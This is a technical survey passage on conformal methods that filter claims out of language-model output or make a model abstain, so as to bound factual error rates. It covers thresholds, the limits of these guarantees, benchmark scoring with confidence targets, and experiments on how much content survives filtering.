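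With 50 calibration prompts and an allowed error of 10%, k is 51 × 0.9 = 45.9, rounded up to 46. The threshold is the 46th smallest of the 50 scores, and the share of correct responses lies between 90% and about 92%. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 prompts, because k must be no larger than n. With fewer, the developer can keep the guarantee only by returning nothing. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score, so a single false claim made with great confidence sets it for every response.

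These probabilities also average over the choice of calibration prompts. A developer who draws 50 prompts once and keeps the same threshold may get a true success rate above or below that average. Here the standard deviation of the true success rate is about 4 percentage points, and roughly one developer in twenty would get a filter that succeeds less than 83% of the time. *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) proves a stronger statement for a related method. With probability 1 − δ over the calibration draw, the success rate misses its target by at most a margin proportional to √(log(1/δ)/n), so quadrupling the number of calibration prompts halves the margin. The method is calibrated to a rate above the target to offset this margin. The proof needs extra assumptions, such as a score distribution with no sudden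 jumps.

### Filtering the Harrison answer

Suppose the model writes five more responses to the question about George Harrison's first solo album, and the filter counts how many support each of the four claims. The counts here are invented.

| Claim | True? | Responses that support it |
|---|---|---|
| His first solo album was "Wonderwall Music" | yes | 5 |
| It appeared in November 1968 | yes | 4 |
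| George Martin produced it | no | 2 |
| He was 25 at the time | yes | 1 |

The age is true but scores lowest because few responses mention it. Counting repetitions measures both how often the model mentions a claim and its confidence in that claim.

If calibration gives a threshold of 2.5, the filter deletes the last two rows and returns something like "George Harrison's first solo album, 'Wonderwall Music', appeared in November 1968." This output is correct and retains 50% of the claims. At a threshold of 1.5, the filter removes the age but keeps the George Martin claim, so the output is still wrong. At 4.5, only the title remains. If all five extra responses had credited Martin, that claim would pass every threshold that keeps any claims at all. The theorem allows such errors on up to 10% of prompts.

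### What the guarantee leaves open

The theorem guarantees only that, on average over prompts, no more than the allowed share of responses contain any false claim. A response with a single wrong date counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

The guarantee doesn't count omissions as errors. Mohri and Hashimoto give an example in which GPT-4 listed four people called John Estes and said it couldn't tell which one the user meant. Filtering left only the blues guitarist Sleepy John Estes. A user who had asked about the Texas politician of that name would get a response about someone else, with no sign that GPT-4 had been unsure whom they meant.

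Empty responses count as successes. When GPT-4 wrote a biography of the athlete Luis Guillermo Rivera, the filter removed every claim, and the merging step advised the user to try a search engine. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026), Chen, Chen and colleagues therefore propose also reporting the share of outputs that are not empty and the share of non-empty outputs that are correct. The second number can be far below the target. Suppose that 40% of outputs are empty and 10% contain a false claim. The 90% guarantee holds, but one in six non-empty outputs contains a false claim. In the worst case that the guarantee allows, 90% of outputs are empty and all the rest contain a false claim.

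Errors can also cluster in one topic. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold on eight topics together, aiming for 80% of filtered responses to be entirely correct. For Gemma-3, an open model from Google, the average was close to that target, but the rate was 88% for films and only 65% for artworks.

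### Why no filter can promise this for every prompt

The natural remedy is a conditional guarantee for each prompt. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how much a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The doctor promises each patient a range that has a 95% chance of containing the true drop, given that patient's age, history and symptoms.

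Without assumptions about how outcomes vary between patients, that promise is worthless. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem, proved by Vovk in 2012 and by Lei and Wasserman in 2014, that when patients' features vary continuously, any method that keeps the promise must give ranges of infinite average length for almost every combination of features. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) similarly describes the result as a choice between trivial sets and no strict guarantee.

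The argument adapts easily to a filter. Some prompts are so unusual that they almost never appear in a calibration set. The calibration data can't rule out that every claim in the model's response to such a prompt is false. If every claim is false, the filter makes an error whenever it returns anything, so to keep a 90% promise it can return something at most 10% of the time. But the filter can't distinguish this case from one in which every claim is true, so in both cases it has to return nothing at least 90% of the time. A filter could keep the promise while ignoring the response, by deleting everything nine times out of ten and showing the full text otherwise.

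Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker requirement, a guarantee for every group that makes up at least a share δ of the population. A crude way to meet it is to use a method that fails for at most αδ of all patients, since it then can't fail for more than α of any group that large. With α at 5% and δ at 10%, this requires ranges with 99.5% coverage instead of 95%, and ranges like that are usually far too wide. They prove that essentially no method does better, because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of people with nothing in common. Choosing the groups in advance avoids this problem.

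### Groups chosen in advance, and a probability for each prompt

In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (2024), Cherian, Gibbs and Candès do this for text. The developer lists a finite number of groups G, such as medical specialities or bands of Wikipedia page views, and the method guarantees

Pr( R ⇒ F(X) | X ∈ G ) = 1 − α  for every G on the list

Mohri and Hashimoto take one quantile of all the safe thresholds, while Cherian and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the quantile from features of the prompt. If the features sort prompts into groups that don't overlap, this is close to calibrating each group separately, but the method also handles overlapping groups. A small random adjustment of the threshold makes the success rate in each group exactly equal to the target. In their test on short biographies, a single threshold gave success rates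 that varied with the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page, while their method kept the rates steady by deleting more claims from biographies of obscure people.

This guarantee is useful but covers only the listed groups, so errors may still cluster inside one, for example among rarely prescribed drugs within "medication". Longer lists also need more labelled data, because calibrating each group separately at 90% takes at least nine labelled prompts per group. With only nine, the most confident false claim in the group sets the threshold.

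Rubashevskii and colleagues train a small neural network to predict the safe threshold from a numerical representation of the prompt, so they need no list. They rescale the scores by the network's prediction, then take a single quantile as before. The overall guarantee holds no matter how poor the predictions are, as long as they train the network on separate data. For Gemma-3, the success rate rose from 65% to 81% on artworks and fell from 88% to 80% on films. No theorem guarantees these figures for each topic, so they are evidence about little beyond the eight topics tested.

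Cherian and colleagues also let the guaranteed probability vary from prompt to prompt. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, how often people need a shingles vaccine. A filter with a fixed 90% guarantee deleted almost the whole response, while their method kept almost all of it and reported a 63% probability that the remaining text contained no false claim. The developer chooses how much text to keep (70% of claims in this experiment), and the method estimates the highest probability that allows this for each prompt.

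Let p(X) be the reported probability and I an interval such as 70% to 80%. The guarantee is that

Pr( R ⇒ F(X) | p(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G ) = E[ p(X) | p(X) ∈ I, X ∈ G ]

Among prompts in the same group with a reported probability between 70% and 80%, the share of responses that are free of error is also between 70% and 80%. In the medical experiment, the reported probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85%.

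A fixed guarantee sets the quality of the output and lets its length vary, whereas a varying guarantee keeps the length and tells the user how likely the output is to contain an error. Few people would act on medical advice that has a 37% chance of containing an error, but readers are better off knowing that figure.

### Partly correct responses

Requiring every claim to be true is strict for long texts, and there are several ways to relax it. Mohri and Hashimoto prove a version in which at least a fraction *a* of the surviving claims must be true, again with probability at least 1 − α. They found only small gains from it.

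Deleting claims can make a partly correct response worse. If a is 0.7 in the Harrison example, the full response passes because three of its four claims are true. A threshold just above 1 deletes the age and leaves two true claims out of three, or 67%, so the response fails. A threshold just above 2 also deletes the George Martin claim, and the response passes again. The algorithm therefore looks for a threshold that is safe and for which every stricter threshold is also safe. Here that is still just above 2, so relaxing the standard to 0.7 doesn't keep any more claims.

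Cherian and colleagues instead allow a fixed number of errors. Their main experiments on biographies permit up to three false claims, because the available scores were poor at picking out falsehoods and a stricter rule would have deleted too much. *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters descriptions of images, bounds the average share of unsupported claims among those kept:

E[ unsupported claims kept / claims kept ] ≤ α

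The share counts as zero if nothing survives. Like any average over claims, this bound reveals little about how many texts are entirely correct.

### Sets of responses

An older approach stays closer to the photographs. The system samples many complete responses to a prompt, a verifier scores them, and the system returns all those that pass a threshold. Ye and colleagues write the goal as

Pr( at least one response in the set is correct ) ≥ 1 − α

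Calibration uses the best score among the correct responses to each prompt. Another version uses a threshold that depends on features of the prompt, so that it is looser for hard questions.

An empty set fails this test because it contains no correct response. The easiest way to pass is to return many responses, but if none of the samples is correct for 15% of prompts, no threshold can reach 90%. The user also still has to find the correct response in the set. Five accounts of "Wonderwall Music" that credit five different producers would satisfy the guarantee if one of them names Harrison. This may be fine when a program can test each candidate, as it can with code, but a reader who could identify the correct account probably didn't need the model's answer.

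### Chains of reasoning

The filter treats each claim as if it could stand alone, but the claims in an argument depend on one another. Rubin-Toles and colleagues give an example in which the model solves a problem about points on a line by computing the slope in two ways and setting the results equal. The ordinary filter deleted the second slope but kept the step that begins "Setting these equal". Every remaining step was true, but a reader could no longer follow the argument.

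They propose a stricter standard, coherent factuality. An ordered list of claims y₁, …, yₘ is coherently factual if

each yᵢ is deducible from y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁, the prompt X and the reference R

The method requires a graph of which claims depend on which, and GPT-4o generates it. Each claim is a node, with an arrow to each claim that depends on it. The filter first removes claims whose risk scores are above a given threshold, then removes any claim that depends on a removed one. Every remaining claim therefore still has all the claims it depends on.

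A response with n claims yields at most n + 1 such graphs. For each calibration prompt, the method finds the lowest risk at which one of these graphs stops being coherently factual, then takes a quantile of those risks as before. A refined version averages each claim's risk with the median risk of the claims built on it, so a claim that leads to dubious ones gets a higher risk score.

The lower bound of 1 − α requires only exchangeability, even if the graphs are poor, as long as people label each surviving argument as a whole. Labelling single claims and relying on the graph for the rest takes less work, but the bound then holds only if the graph is correct. On competition mathematics, the method reached 90% coherent factuality while keeping about 80% of the claims.

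The filter can cut off the end of a coherent argument, because any opening part of a sound proof is itself sound. At the 90% level, 64% of the error-free outputs contained the correct final answer, the same share as with the ordinary filter.

The method suits tasks with a clear logical order. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs made no sense and some contained cycles. GPT-4o also struggled with long arguments. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) raises a similar objection, that the true dependencies may be unavailable in practice. Claims in biographies can still depend on each other, though. For example, "He was 25 at the time" loses its meaning if the filter deletes the date, unless the splitting step has already rewritten it as a complete statement.

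### What the theorem assumes

An entailment judge who wrongly rejects true claims raises the threshold, which costs content but does no other harm. A lenient judge is worse. Let η be the probability that a filtered response contains a false claim and the judge passes all of it anyway. The share of responses that are really free of error is then at least

1 − α − η

so with α at 10% and η at 5%, the promise shrinks from 90% to 85%. In the medical experiment by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo decided whether a reference answer supported each claim, and another language model had written many of those reference answers. The 63% for the shingles response is therefore the probability that GPT-3.5-Turbo would find every claim supported, which a patient could easily mistake for the probability that the advice is correct.

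Merging must not change the content of the claims. Formally, the reference must entail the merged text exactly when it entails every claim that went into it. Mohri and Hashimoto prompt GPT-4 to use only the facts provided, but this doesn't guarantee that the condition holds. In one of their filtered biographies, the Indian high jumper Sharad Kumar pursued his passion "despite his condition", although the filter had deleted the sentence about his polio. The leftover phrase is only puzzling, but a model that smooths over gaps may also add a cause or a date. Mohri and Hashimoto suggest showing the surviving claims next to the merged text so that users can compare them. Printing only the list would be even safer, but somewhat harder to read.

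*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism of merging and avoids both steps. Its system draws complete responses from the model and accepts one only if the product of its claims' confidence scores exceeds a calibrated threshold. The system can always abstain, and abstaining always counts as correct. In the Harrison case, claims with scores of 0.95, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.4 have a product of 0.31, while a response that never mentions a producer scores 0.77 and is more likely to pass. The user reads the prose as the model wrote it. But each extra claim can only lower the product, so the rule favours short responses. The method also still depends on the judge and on exchangeability.

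Exchangeability is probably the hardest assumption to satisfy outside an experiment. It applies to every step that produces a claim and its score, so a developer who replaces the model, or even rewords the splitting prompt, has to calibrate again. The guarantee for a filter calibrated on biographies doesn't extend to legal questions, and Chen and colleagues found that the guarantee does fail when prompts differ from the calibration data. Cherian and colleagues' method can account for shifts that the developer describes in advance. For any other shift, the developer has to label some of the new responses to check whether the threshold still works.

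## Theorems on abstaining to bound the error rate

Filtering helps little when a response contains a single claim. If a user asks only for someone's birthday, deleting the doubtful claim leaves nothing, so the system must either answer or abstain. The theory of that choice is much older than language models. It mostly concerns how often the system is wrong when it does answer, a rate that filters do not bound.

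### The reject option

Early machines for reading printed characters had to cope with worn type and noisy sensors. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) assigned a loss to misreading a character and also to rejecting one, since a person presumably has to read the rejected character instead. Chow looked for the system with the lowest expected loss, or alternatively the one with the lowest error rate for a given rejection rate.

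Suppose an error costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and abstaining costs c, which lies between 0 and 1. If the system's best answer is right with probability p, answering has an expected cost of 1 − p. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when 1 − p < c, so the system should

answer if p > 1 − c, and otherwise abstain

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states this as Chow's rule and lets c vary with the input, so a question about drug doses could have a higher threshold than one about films. The rule doesn't require the exact value of p, only which side of the threshold it is on. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the system answers only when p is above 0.8, whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

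Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), shows that the error rate can be calculated from the rejection rates at different thresholds. Suppose a developer lowers the threshold from 0.80 to 0.79 and the system answers another 2% of prompts. Each of these answers has about a 0.795 probability of being right, so together they add 2% × 0.205, or about 0.4 percentage points, to the share of prompts with a wrong answer. Adding up such steps, starting from the strictest threshold, gives the total error rate without any labelled answers. This works only if the probabilities are accurate. A language model's often aren't, so guarantees for language models rely on labelled test questions instead.

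### Errors among answers and errors over all prompts

Selective prediction, the field that grew out of this work, describes a system by its answer rate and its error rate among answers. Multiplying them gives the error rate over all prompts, which counts silence as correct. People often confuse the two error rates, although

error rate among answers = error rate over all prompts / answer rate

A promise of at most 10% errors over all prompts therefore permits very different things depending on how often the system answers.

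| Answer rate | Share of answers that may be wrong |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |

A system that answers one prompt in five and gets half of those answers wrong makes errors on only 10% of all prompts, so it can still meet this guarantee. On SimpleQA, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave wrong answers to 26% of all prompts, but 54% of the answers it gave were wrong.

Emmenegger and colleagues' system draws whole responses, counts an abstention as correct, and bounds the error rate over all prompts. This is easier than bounding the error rate among answers. A stricter threshold can only remove errors, and abstaining on every prompt removes all of them. But the error rate among answers can rise as the threshold gets stricter, for instance if the model's most confident answers are popular misconceptions, and it is undefined if the system never answers.

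An operator who pays for every mistake may reasonably care about the error rate over all prompts. But a reader who has received an answer needs the error rate among answers, which the rest of this section covers. This rate is still an average, so errors may cluster in one topic, as they can with filters.

### What a finite test can establish

Nobody can observe the true error rate, only the errors in a test. Suppose a system with a fixed threshold answers 300 test questions and gets every one right. If its true error rate were 1%, the probability of 300 right answers in a row would be

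0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

Any higher error rate would make such a run even less likely. The 95% upper limit on the error rate is therefore about 0.99%, the value of θ at which (1 − θ)³⁰⁰ = 0.05.

The same reasoning works when the test turns up some errors. For k errors among n answers, the upper limit at confidence 1 − δ is the θ that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) θⁱ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = δ

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The left side is the binomial probability of seeing k errors or fewer if the true rate is θ. With three errors in 300 answers, the observed rate is 1% but the upper limit is about 2.6%.

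Here n counts only the answers. If a developer tries 1,000 questions and the system abstains on 700, n is 300. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, prove that the formula remains valid in this case, because once we know how many questions the system answered, the number of errors among them follows a binomial distribution. They also consider a simpler limit based on Hoeffding's inequality:

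k/n + √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

This bound is valid but much looser. With 300 error-free answers, it is 7.1% instead of 1%, and lowering it to 1% takes about 15,000 error-free answers.

Both limits assume that the test questions are independent draws from the same population as future prompts. Dong and Shinnou state the assumption as exchangeability, but their proof uses independence, which is stronger. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) departs from this setting with a method that learns when to abstain during use, from partial feedback.

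### Choosing the threshold on the same data

Developers rarely know the right threshold in advance, so they might try 20 of them on the test data and keep the most permissive one whose upper limit is below the target. Each of the 20 limits has up to a 5% chance of being too low, and the search favours thresholds that did well on the test data by luck. If each limit independently had exactly a 5% chance of being too low, at least one would be too low 64% of the time. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a confidence score may rank errors well without certifying the error rate of the answers it selects.

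Dong and Shinnou handle this with a standard correction. The developer fixes K candidate thresholds before looking at any outcomes, computes each upper limit at confidence 1 − δ/K instead of 1 − δ, and picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is at most ε. The chance that any of the K limits is too low is then at most K × δ/K = δ, so the guarantee holds whichever threshold the developer ends up with:

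Pr( no threshold qualifies, or the error rate among answers ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The correction has a smaller effect than one might expect. With 20 candidates and δ at 5%, it raises the upper limit on the error rate after 300 flawless answers from 1% to 2%. Certifying an error rate of 1% takes 597 flawless answers instead of 299.

The algorithm in Dong and Shinnou's paper omits the correction. It tries every score in the calibration data and computes each limit at confidence 1 − δ, so a developer who copied it would not have the theorem's guarantee. A simple alternative is to choose the threshold on one set of questions and compute the upper limit on another. This requires no correction, but the developer has to label both sets.

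### Selective generation

Applying these theorems requires someone to decide which test answers are right. That is easy when a program picks labels from a fixed list. A 2017 algorithm by Geifman and El-Yaniv, which bounds the error rate of such programs, checks whether the answer and the stored label are identical. It is harder for free text, because a correct answer can be phrased in many ways. *Selective Generation for Controllable Language Models* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a question about who plays Draco Malfoy. The stored answer names Thomas Andrew Felton and the model's answer names Tom Felton, so a test for identical text would count a correct answer as an error.

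Lee and colleagues use entailment instead. An answer is correct if it entails the stored answer, however the model words it. Their system returns either the model's text or "I don't know", and they prove that

Pr( Pr( Y is wrong | the system answers ) ≤ ε ) ≥ 1 − δ

The inner probability is over future prompts, and the outer one is over the choice of calibration data. In most of the experiments, ε was 25% and δ was 2%. With these values, if many developers each calibrated a system on their own data, at most about 2% of them would get a system that is wrong in more than a quarter of its answers.

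Mohri and Hashimoto require the reference to entail the response, so every claim in the response must be true. Lee and colleagues instead require the response to entail the stored answer, so the response must contain the right answer but may also contain false claims. For example, "'Wonderwall Music', which George Martin produced, appeared in November 1968" entails the stored answer "'Wonderwall Music' appeared in November 1968", so it would count as correct despite the false claim about Martin.

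The labels can be even more lenient. One model, asked when the film about Benjamin Button came out, replied that "The Curious Journey of Benjamin Button" was released in 2008. Lee and colleagues list the reply as correct, although the stored answer is 25 December 2008, which the year alone doesn't entail, and the title should be "The Curious Case of Benjamin Button". A reader would probably forgive the reply, but the theorem bounds only the errors counted by the labels, which are looser here than the definition.

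Labelling is also slow. People labelled about 4,600 answers from GPT-3.5-Turbo for the experiments. To stretch such labels further, Lee and colleagues add questions that have a stored answer but no human verdict on the model's answer. A trained entailment classifier supplies the missing verdicts, and the method accounts for its mistakes. Among the prompts that the system answers,

error rate = share the classifier marks wrong + errors it marks right − right answers it marks wrong

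with all three terms as shares of the answers. The unlabelled questions give a precise upper limit on the share that the classifier marks wrong. The human labels set the classifier's cut-off, so that the errors it marks right stay below a chosen level, and they also give a lower limit on the right answers it marks wrong. If the three limits are 12%, 4% and 3%, the error rate is at most 13%. With three quarters of the human labels and 10,000 unlabelled questions, the system answered 73% of questions to GPT-3.5-Turbo, against 75% for a version that used all the labels and nothing else.

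The bound was loose. When the permitted error rate was 25%, GPT-3.5-Turbo was wrong in 16% of its answers and Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in only 7%. A tighter bound would have let both systems answer more questions.

Computer code is easier to label because a program can run it. *Towards Functional Correctness of Code Models with Selective Generation* (Jeong, Kim and Park, 2026) replaces the human verdicts with automatically generated tests, each pairing an input with the expected output. Code counts as correct if it would pass at least a chosen share of these tests. The guarantee has the same form as Lee and colleagues', but it covers only faults that the tests can reveal, and code that fails a few tests may still count as correct.

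### When no threshold meets the target

Sometimes no threshold qualifies because the test is too small. If the system answers 50 questions without an error, the 95% upper confidence limit on its error rate is 5.8%, so a developer can't certify an error rate of at most 5%, even with a single threshold fixed in advance. The developer could do so if the system answered nine more questions without an error.

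More labels don't help if the confidence score is poor. Suppose a model would be right on 60% of prompts if it answered them all. If its score is unrelated to correctness, 40% of its answers are wrong at every threshold, and no amount of testing will certify an error rate of 10%.

Even a perfect score has a price. With 100 prompts, the best possible system would give all 60 right answers and add wrong ones only until they made up 10% of the total. That comes to about 67 answers, so it would abstain on at least a third of prompts. In general, if a model is wrong on a share μ of prompts when it answers everything, and μ is above the target ε, then

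share of prompts on which it abstains ≥ (μ − ε) / (1 − ε)

*When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs* (2026) proves this floor and shows that it applies to every valid method, regardless of the score or the amount of calibration data. A score that ranks answers imperfectly adds abstentions beyond this floor.

If Dong and Shinnou's method cannot meet the target error rate, it reports that the target is unattainable. In the same situation, Lee and colleagues' method still returns a system, along with the lowest error limit it could establish. A developer who asks for a limit of 5% may therefore get a system with a proven limit of 12%, and has to quote the 12%.

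### Confidence targets in tests

These methods leave the model unchanged and screen each answer before showing it. Developers can also train a model to abstain when it is unsure, but the usual tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess with a 1% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.01, while "I don't know" scores zero. Of ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine give no credit for abstaining. In the tenth, WildBench, abstaining may score lower than an answer rated "fair" that contains factual errors.

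In their 2025 paper, they propose adding a confidence target t to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and explain that a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and an error costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive when p is above t and negative when p is below it. Since abstaining scores zero, a model that wants the highest expected score should answer in the first case and abstain in the second. A target of 0.5 gives a penalty of 1, a target of 0.75 gives 3, and a target of 0.9 gives 9. (The 2025 paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, which doesn't fit its own formula. The 2026 paper has 3.)

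The rule is Chow's, with the loss for abstaining set to 1 − t. Exam boards have also long penalized wrong answers, as in earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues' main addition for language models is that the question itself should state the target. If it doesn't, bold models do best under lenient scoring and cautious ones under harsh scoring. Stating the target makes the same policy best for every target and lets testers check whether a model follows it.

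Models change how often they abstain when told how answers will be scored. When Kalai and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA in 2026, it abstained on 63.2% of the questions by default, but on 1.5% when told that only right answers would earn credit. Roughly 9% of the extra answers were right, so the default abstentions had mostly avoided errors.

The scoring also affects which techniques look worthwhile. Kalai and colleagues tested a simple check in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the check lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 71% to 61%, so a developer who cared about leaderboards would have dropped it. With a stated penalty of one point per error, the check raised the average score from 0.46 to 0.55.

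The penalty gives the model an incentive to abstain when it is unsure, but it doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because the derivation assumes that the model knows p. Suppose the model is 95% confident in answers that are right only 60% of the time. At a target of 0.9 it will answer, losing three points per question on average, and the user will still get the wrong answers. A negative average score means that more than 1 − t of the answers were wrong. The four frontier models that scored below zero with penalties of 3 and 9 therefore got more than 25% and more than 10% of their answers wrong, respectively, despite instructions that set confidence targets of 75% and 90%.

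If a model's confidence were exactly right and it followed the rule, its error rate among answers would stay below 1 − t. But showing that it does requires labelled questions and an upper limit on the error rate, as with any other system. The same is true of *I-CALM* (2026), which influences when a model abstains only through the wording of the prompt. It aims to withhold answers that are likely to be wrong and to avoid indiscriminate abstention, which also withholds right ones. Better incentives can let a system meet its target while answering a larger share of questions, so they complement the theorems.

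### Short questions and long texts

Abstaining on a whole response works much better for short questions than for long texts. When a response makes a single claim, abstaining loses one answer that was probably wrong anyway. In the Harrison example, abstaining would lose three true claims to avoid one false one, while a filter could in principle delete only the claim about George Martin.

The minimum abstention rate depends on how often a model's responses are correct before filtering. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, GPT-4's unfiltered responses were entirely correct 78% of the time on short questions and about 30% of the time on biographies. To ensure that at most 10% of the responses it shows contain errors, even a system with a perfect confidence score would have to abstain on at least 13% of the short questions and at least 67% of the biographies.

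Real scores are likely to do worse on long texts. One score Lee and colleagues use is the probability the model gives to its whole answer. This is a product of word probabilities, so it shrinks as the text gets longer, even if every claim is true. Their definition of correctness also requires a stored answer, which a biography doesn't have. Confidence targets have a similar problem. Kalai and colleagues can fit biographies into their framework by counting any response with a falsehood as an error, but they accept that degrees of error would be more natural.

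A developer could instead apply the threshold to each claim separately and bound the error rate among the claims that remain. The binomial formula would then be valid only if the claims were independent, but claims in the same biography tend to be wrong together. So 300 correct claims from ten biographies are much weaker evidence of a low error rate than 300 correct answers to unrelated questions.

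## Experiments on how much useful content survives

The theorems limit how often a filtered response contains a false claim, or how often an answer is wrong. They don't limit how much text the system deletes or how many prompts it declines. Both depend on how well its confidence scores separate true claims from false ones, which researchers can only find out by experiment.

### The 2024 test on GPT-4

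Mohri and Hashimoto had GPT-4 answer 50 prompts from each of three datasets: FActScore (requests for biographies), Natural Questions (real Google searches) and MATH (competition problems). They checked every claim in the answers with Google and labelled it factual, subjective, unverifiable or false, counting factual and subjective claims as correct. They then randomly split each set of 50 prompts in half 1,000 times, each time calibrating the filter on one half and testing it on the other.

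On average, the share of error-free responses matched the target closely. The theorem already predicts this match because random halves of one dataset are exchangeable by construction, so the test mainly confirms that the program works as the proof assumes. It does not show how the method would perform on prompts from elsewhere. The share also varied between splits, with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points, partly because each half had only 25 prompts.

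The retention figures are more informative, since no theorem predicts them. Only 25% to 30% of the biographies were free of error before filtering. The filter raised this to about 80% and kept around half of the claims. GPT-4 did better on the other two datasets before filtering, so the filter could delete less. Removing a quarter of the claims on Natural Questions raised the share of error-free answers by about 15 percentage points, and removing a tenth on MATH raised it by a similar amount.

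The filter removed about half the claims from most biographies, rather than nearly everything from the hard ones and little from the rest. The filtered biography of Michael Valpy, a Canadian journalist, still covered his newspaper, books and teaching but lost his date of birth and award nominations. The biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore, a Romanian activist from Bessarabia, retained little beyond his years of birth and death, and lost his campaign to unite the region with Romania. A 50% retention rate can therefore leave a decent short biography or little more than a person's dates.

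### Medical questions

Cherian and colleagues ran a larger experiment, with over 4,000 medical questions answered by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They used 1,421 questions to tune the method and randomly split the rest into 2,354 for calibration and 500 for testing, repeating the split 100 times. When they aimed for 90% of responses to be error-free and scored confidence by how often a claim recurred in repeated responses, the method kept an average of 24% of claims.

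They then combined four scores: this frequency, the model's stated confidence, the claim's position in the response, and the probability the model assigns to a one-word verdict on the claim. They trained the weights on these scores to keep as many claims as possible after filtering. Mean retention rose to 39%, a large improvement, but the filter still removed about three in five claims on average.

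The alternative is to offer a weaker guarantee, such as the 63% level at which the answer about shingles vaccines kept nearly all of its content. With this model and these scores, a developer could rarely offer both a strong guarantee and a full answer.

### Output that is correct and useless

Retention misses an important kind of failure, in which the output is true and non-empty but doesn't answer the question. For example, a user might ask when "Wonderwall Music" came out, and the filter might return "'Wonderwall Music' is an album by George Harrison". Chen and colleagues therefore measure sufficient correctness, the share of outputs that contain enough correct information to answer the prompt.

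A low score may be due to the model, since a filter can't add an answer that the original response lacked. A second measure, conditional sufficient correctness, accounts for this by dividing the number of sufficient outputs after filtering by the number before. If 80% of responses are sufficient before filtering and 40% afterwards, conditional sufficient correctness is 50%. Chen and colleagues report that it consistently matches or exceeds the unconditional figure, but the formula guarantees this because it divides that figure by a number no larger than one. Only the size of the gap is informative, because it shows how often the original response was already inadequate.

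The experiments use 13 open models, ranging from 135 million to 117 billion parameters, on 601 biographies and about 1,000 questions each from MATH and Natural Questions. All the systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model receives reference documents along with the prompt. A small OpenAI model, gpt-5-nano, splits the responses into claims, labels them and merges the surviving claims.

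At high factuality targets, filters often returned nothing, and few true claims survived under any of the scores tested. Providing good documents helped more, which makes sense because a document can supply missing facts, while a filter can only remove claims. Given the subject's Wikipedia page, Qwen3-4B, a small open model, wrote biographies of obscure people about as well as GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

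Larger scoring models were not reliably better. Scores from the Llama family improved with size, but the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, gave scores as useful as the 32-billion-parameter version's. Asking the model for a number worked better than asking for yes or no, and averaging several scores helped. Asking it to reason step by step made no consistent difference.

A developer may not need a large language model for scoring. On biographies, a small model trained only to judge entailment matched or beat the language models' confidence scores, but on mathematics the language models kept more true claims. Chen and colleagues report that the small model uses more than 100 times less computation. Their estimates for a single scoring run are 29 times less than gpt-oss-20b and 67 times less than Qwen3-8B. The figure of more than 100 may reflect averaging five runs, which would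 raise 29 to about 147.

The labels are open to some doubt. Two graduate students checked 200 claims from the biographies. gpt-5-nano agreed with one student on 76.5% of the claims and with the other on 77%, while the students agreed with each other on only 73%. The model was therefore about as good a judge as either student, but when people disagree on 27% of claims, the difference between a 90% and a 95% target depends heavily on who labels them.

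The experiments also assume perfect retrieval. For a biography, the system always receives the right Wikipedia page, and for a Google query, it receives the passage that annotators marked as the answer. For MATH, gpt-5-nano wrote the background material, so the reference is another model's output. A real search can return the wrong page or none, so the usefulness figures are probably optimistic.

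Two later papers drop this assumption. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) tests filters on systems that search several times, rewriting the query and accumulating evidence. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (2026) tests them on agents that decide what to look up and when to stop. In the agent experiments, stricter targets again produced more responses that were fully supported, but removed more of their content. The filter applies its threshold only after the agent has finished writing, so it can't make up for a passage the agent never found.

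### Other models' claims and planted falsehoods

Chen and colleagues also broke exchangeability on purpose. In one experiment, they filtered text from Qwen3-4B with a threshold calibrated on the 50 GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. The share of error-free outputs could fall below the target, especially at high targets, and the shortfall was largest on mathematics. When they calibrated on 50 of Qwen3-4B's own responses instead, the shortfall largely disappeared.

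Filtering with some entailment scores seemed to withstand the mismatch, but only by deleting many true claims. This apparent robustness did not carry over to Llama-3.2-3B. The prompts came from the same datasets throughout, so changing only the model that writes the text can be enough to void the guarantee.

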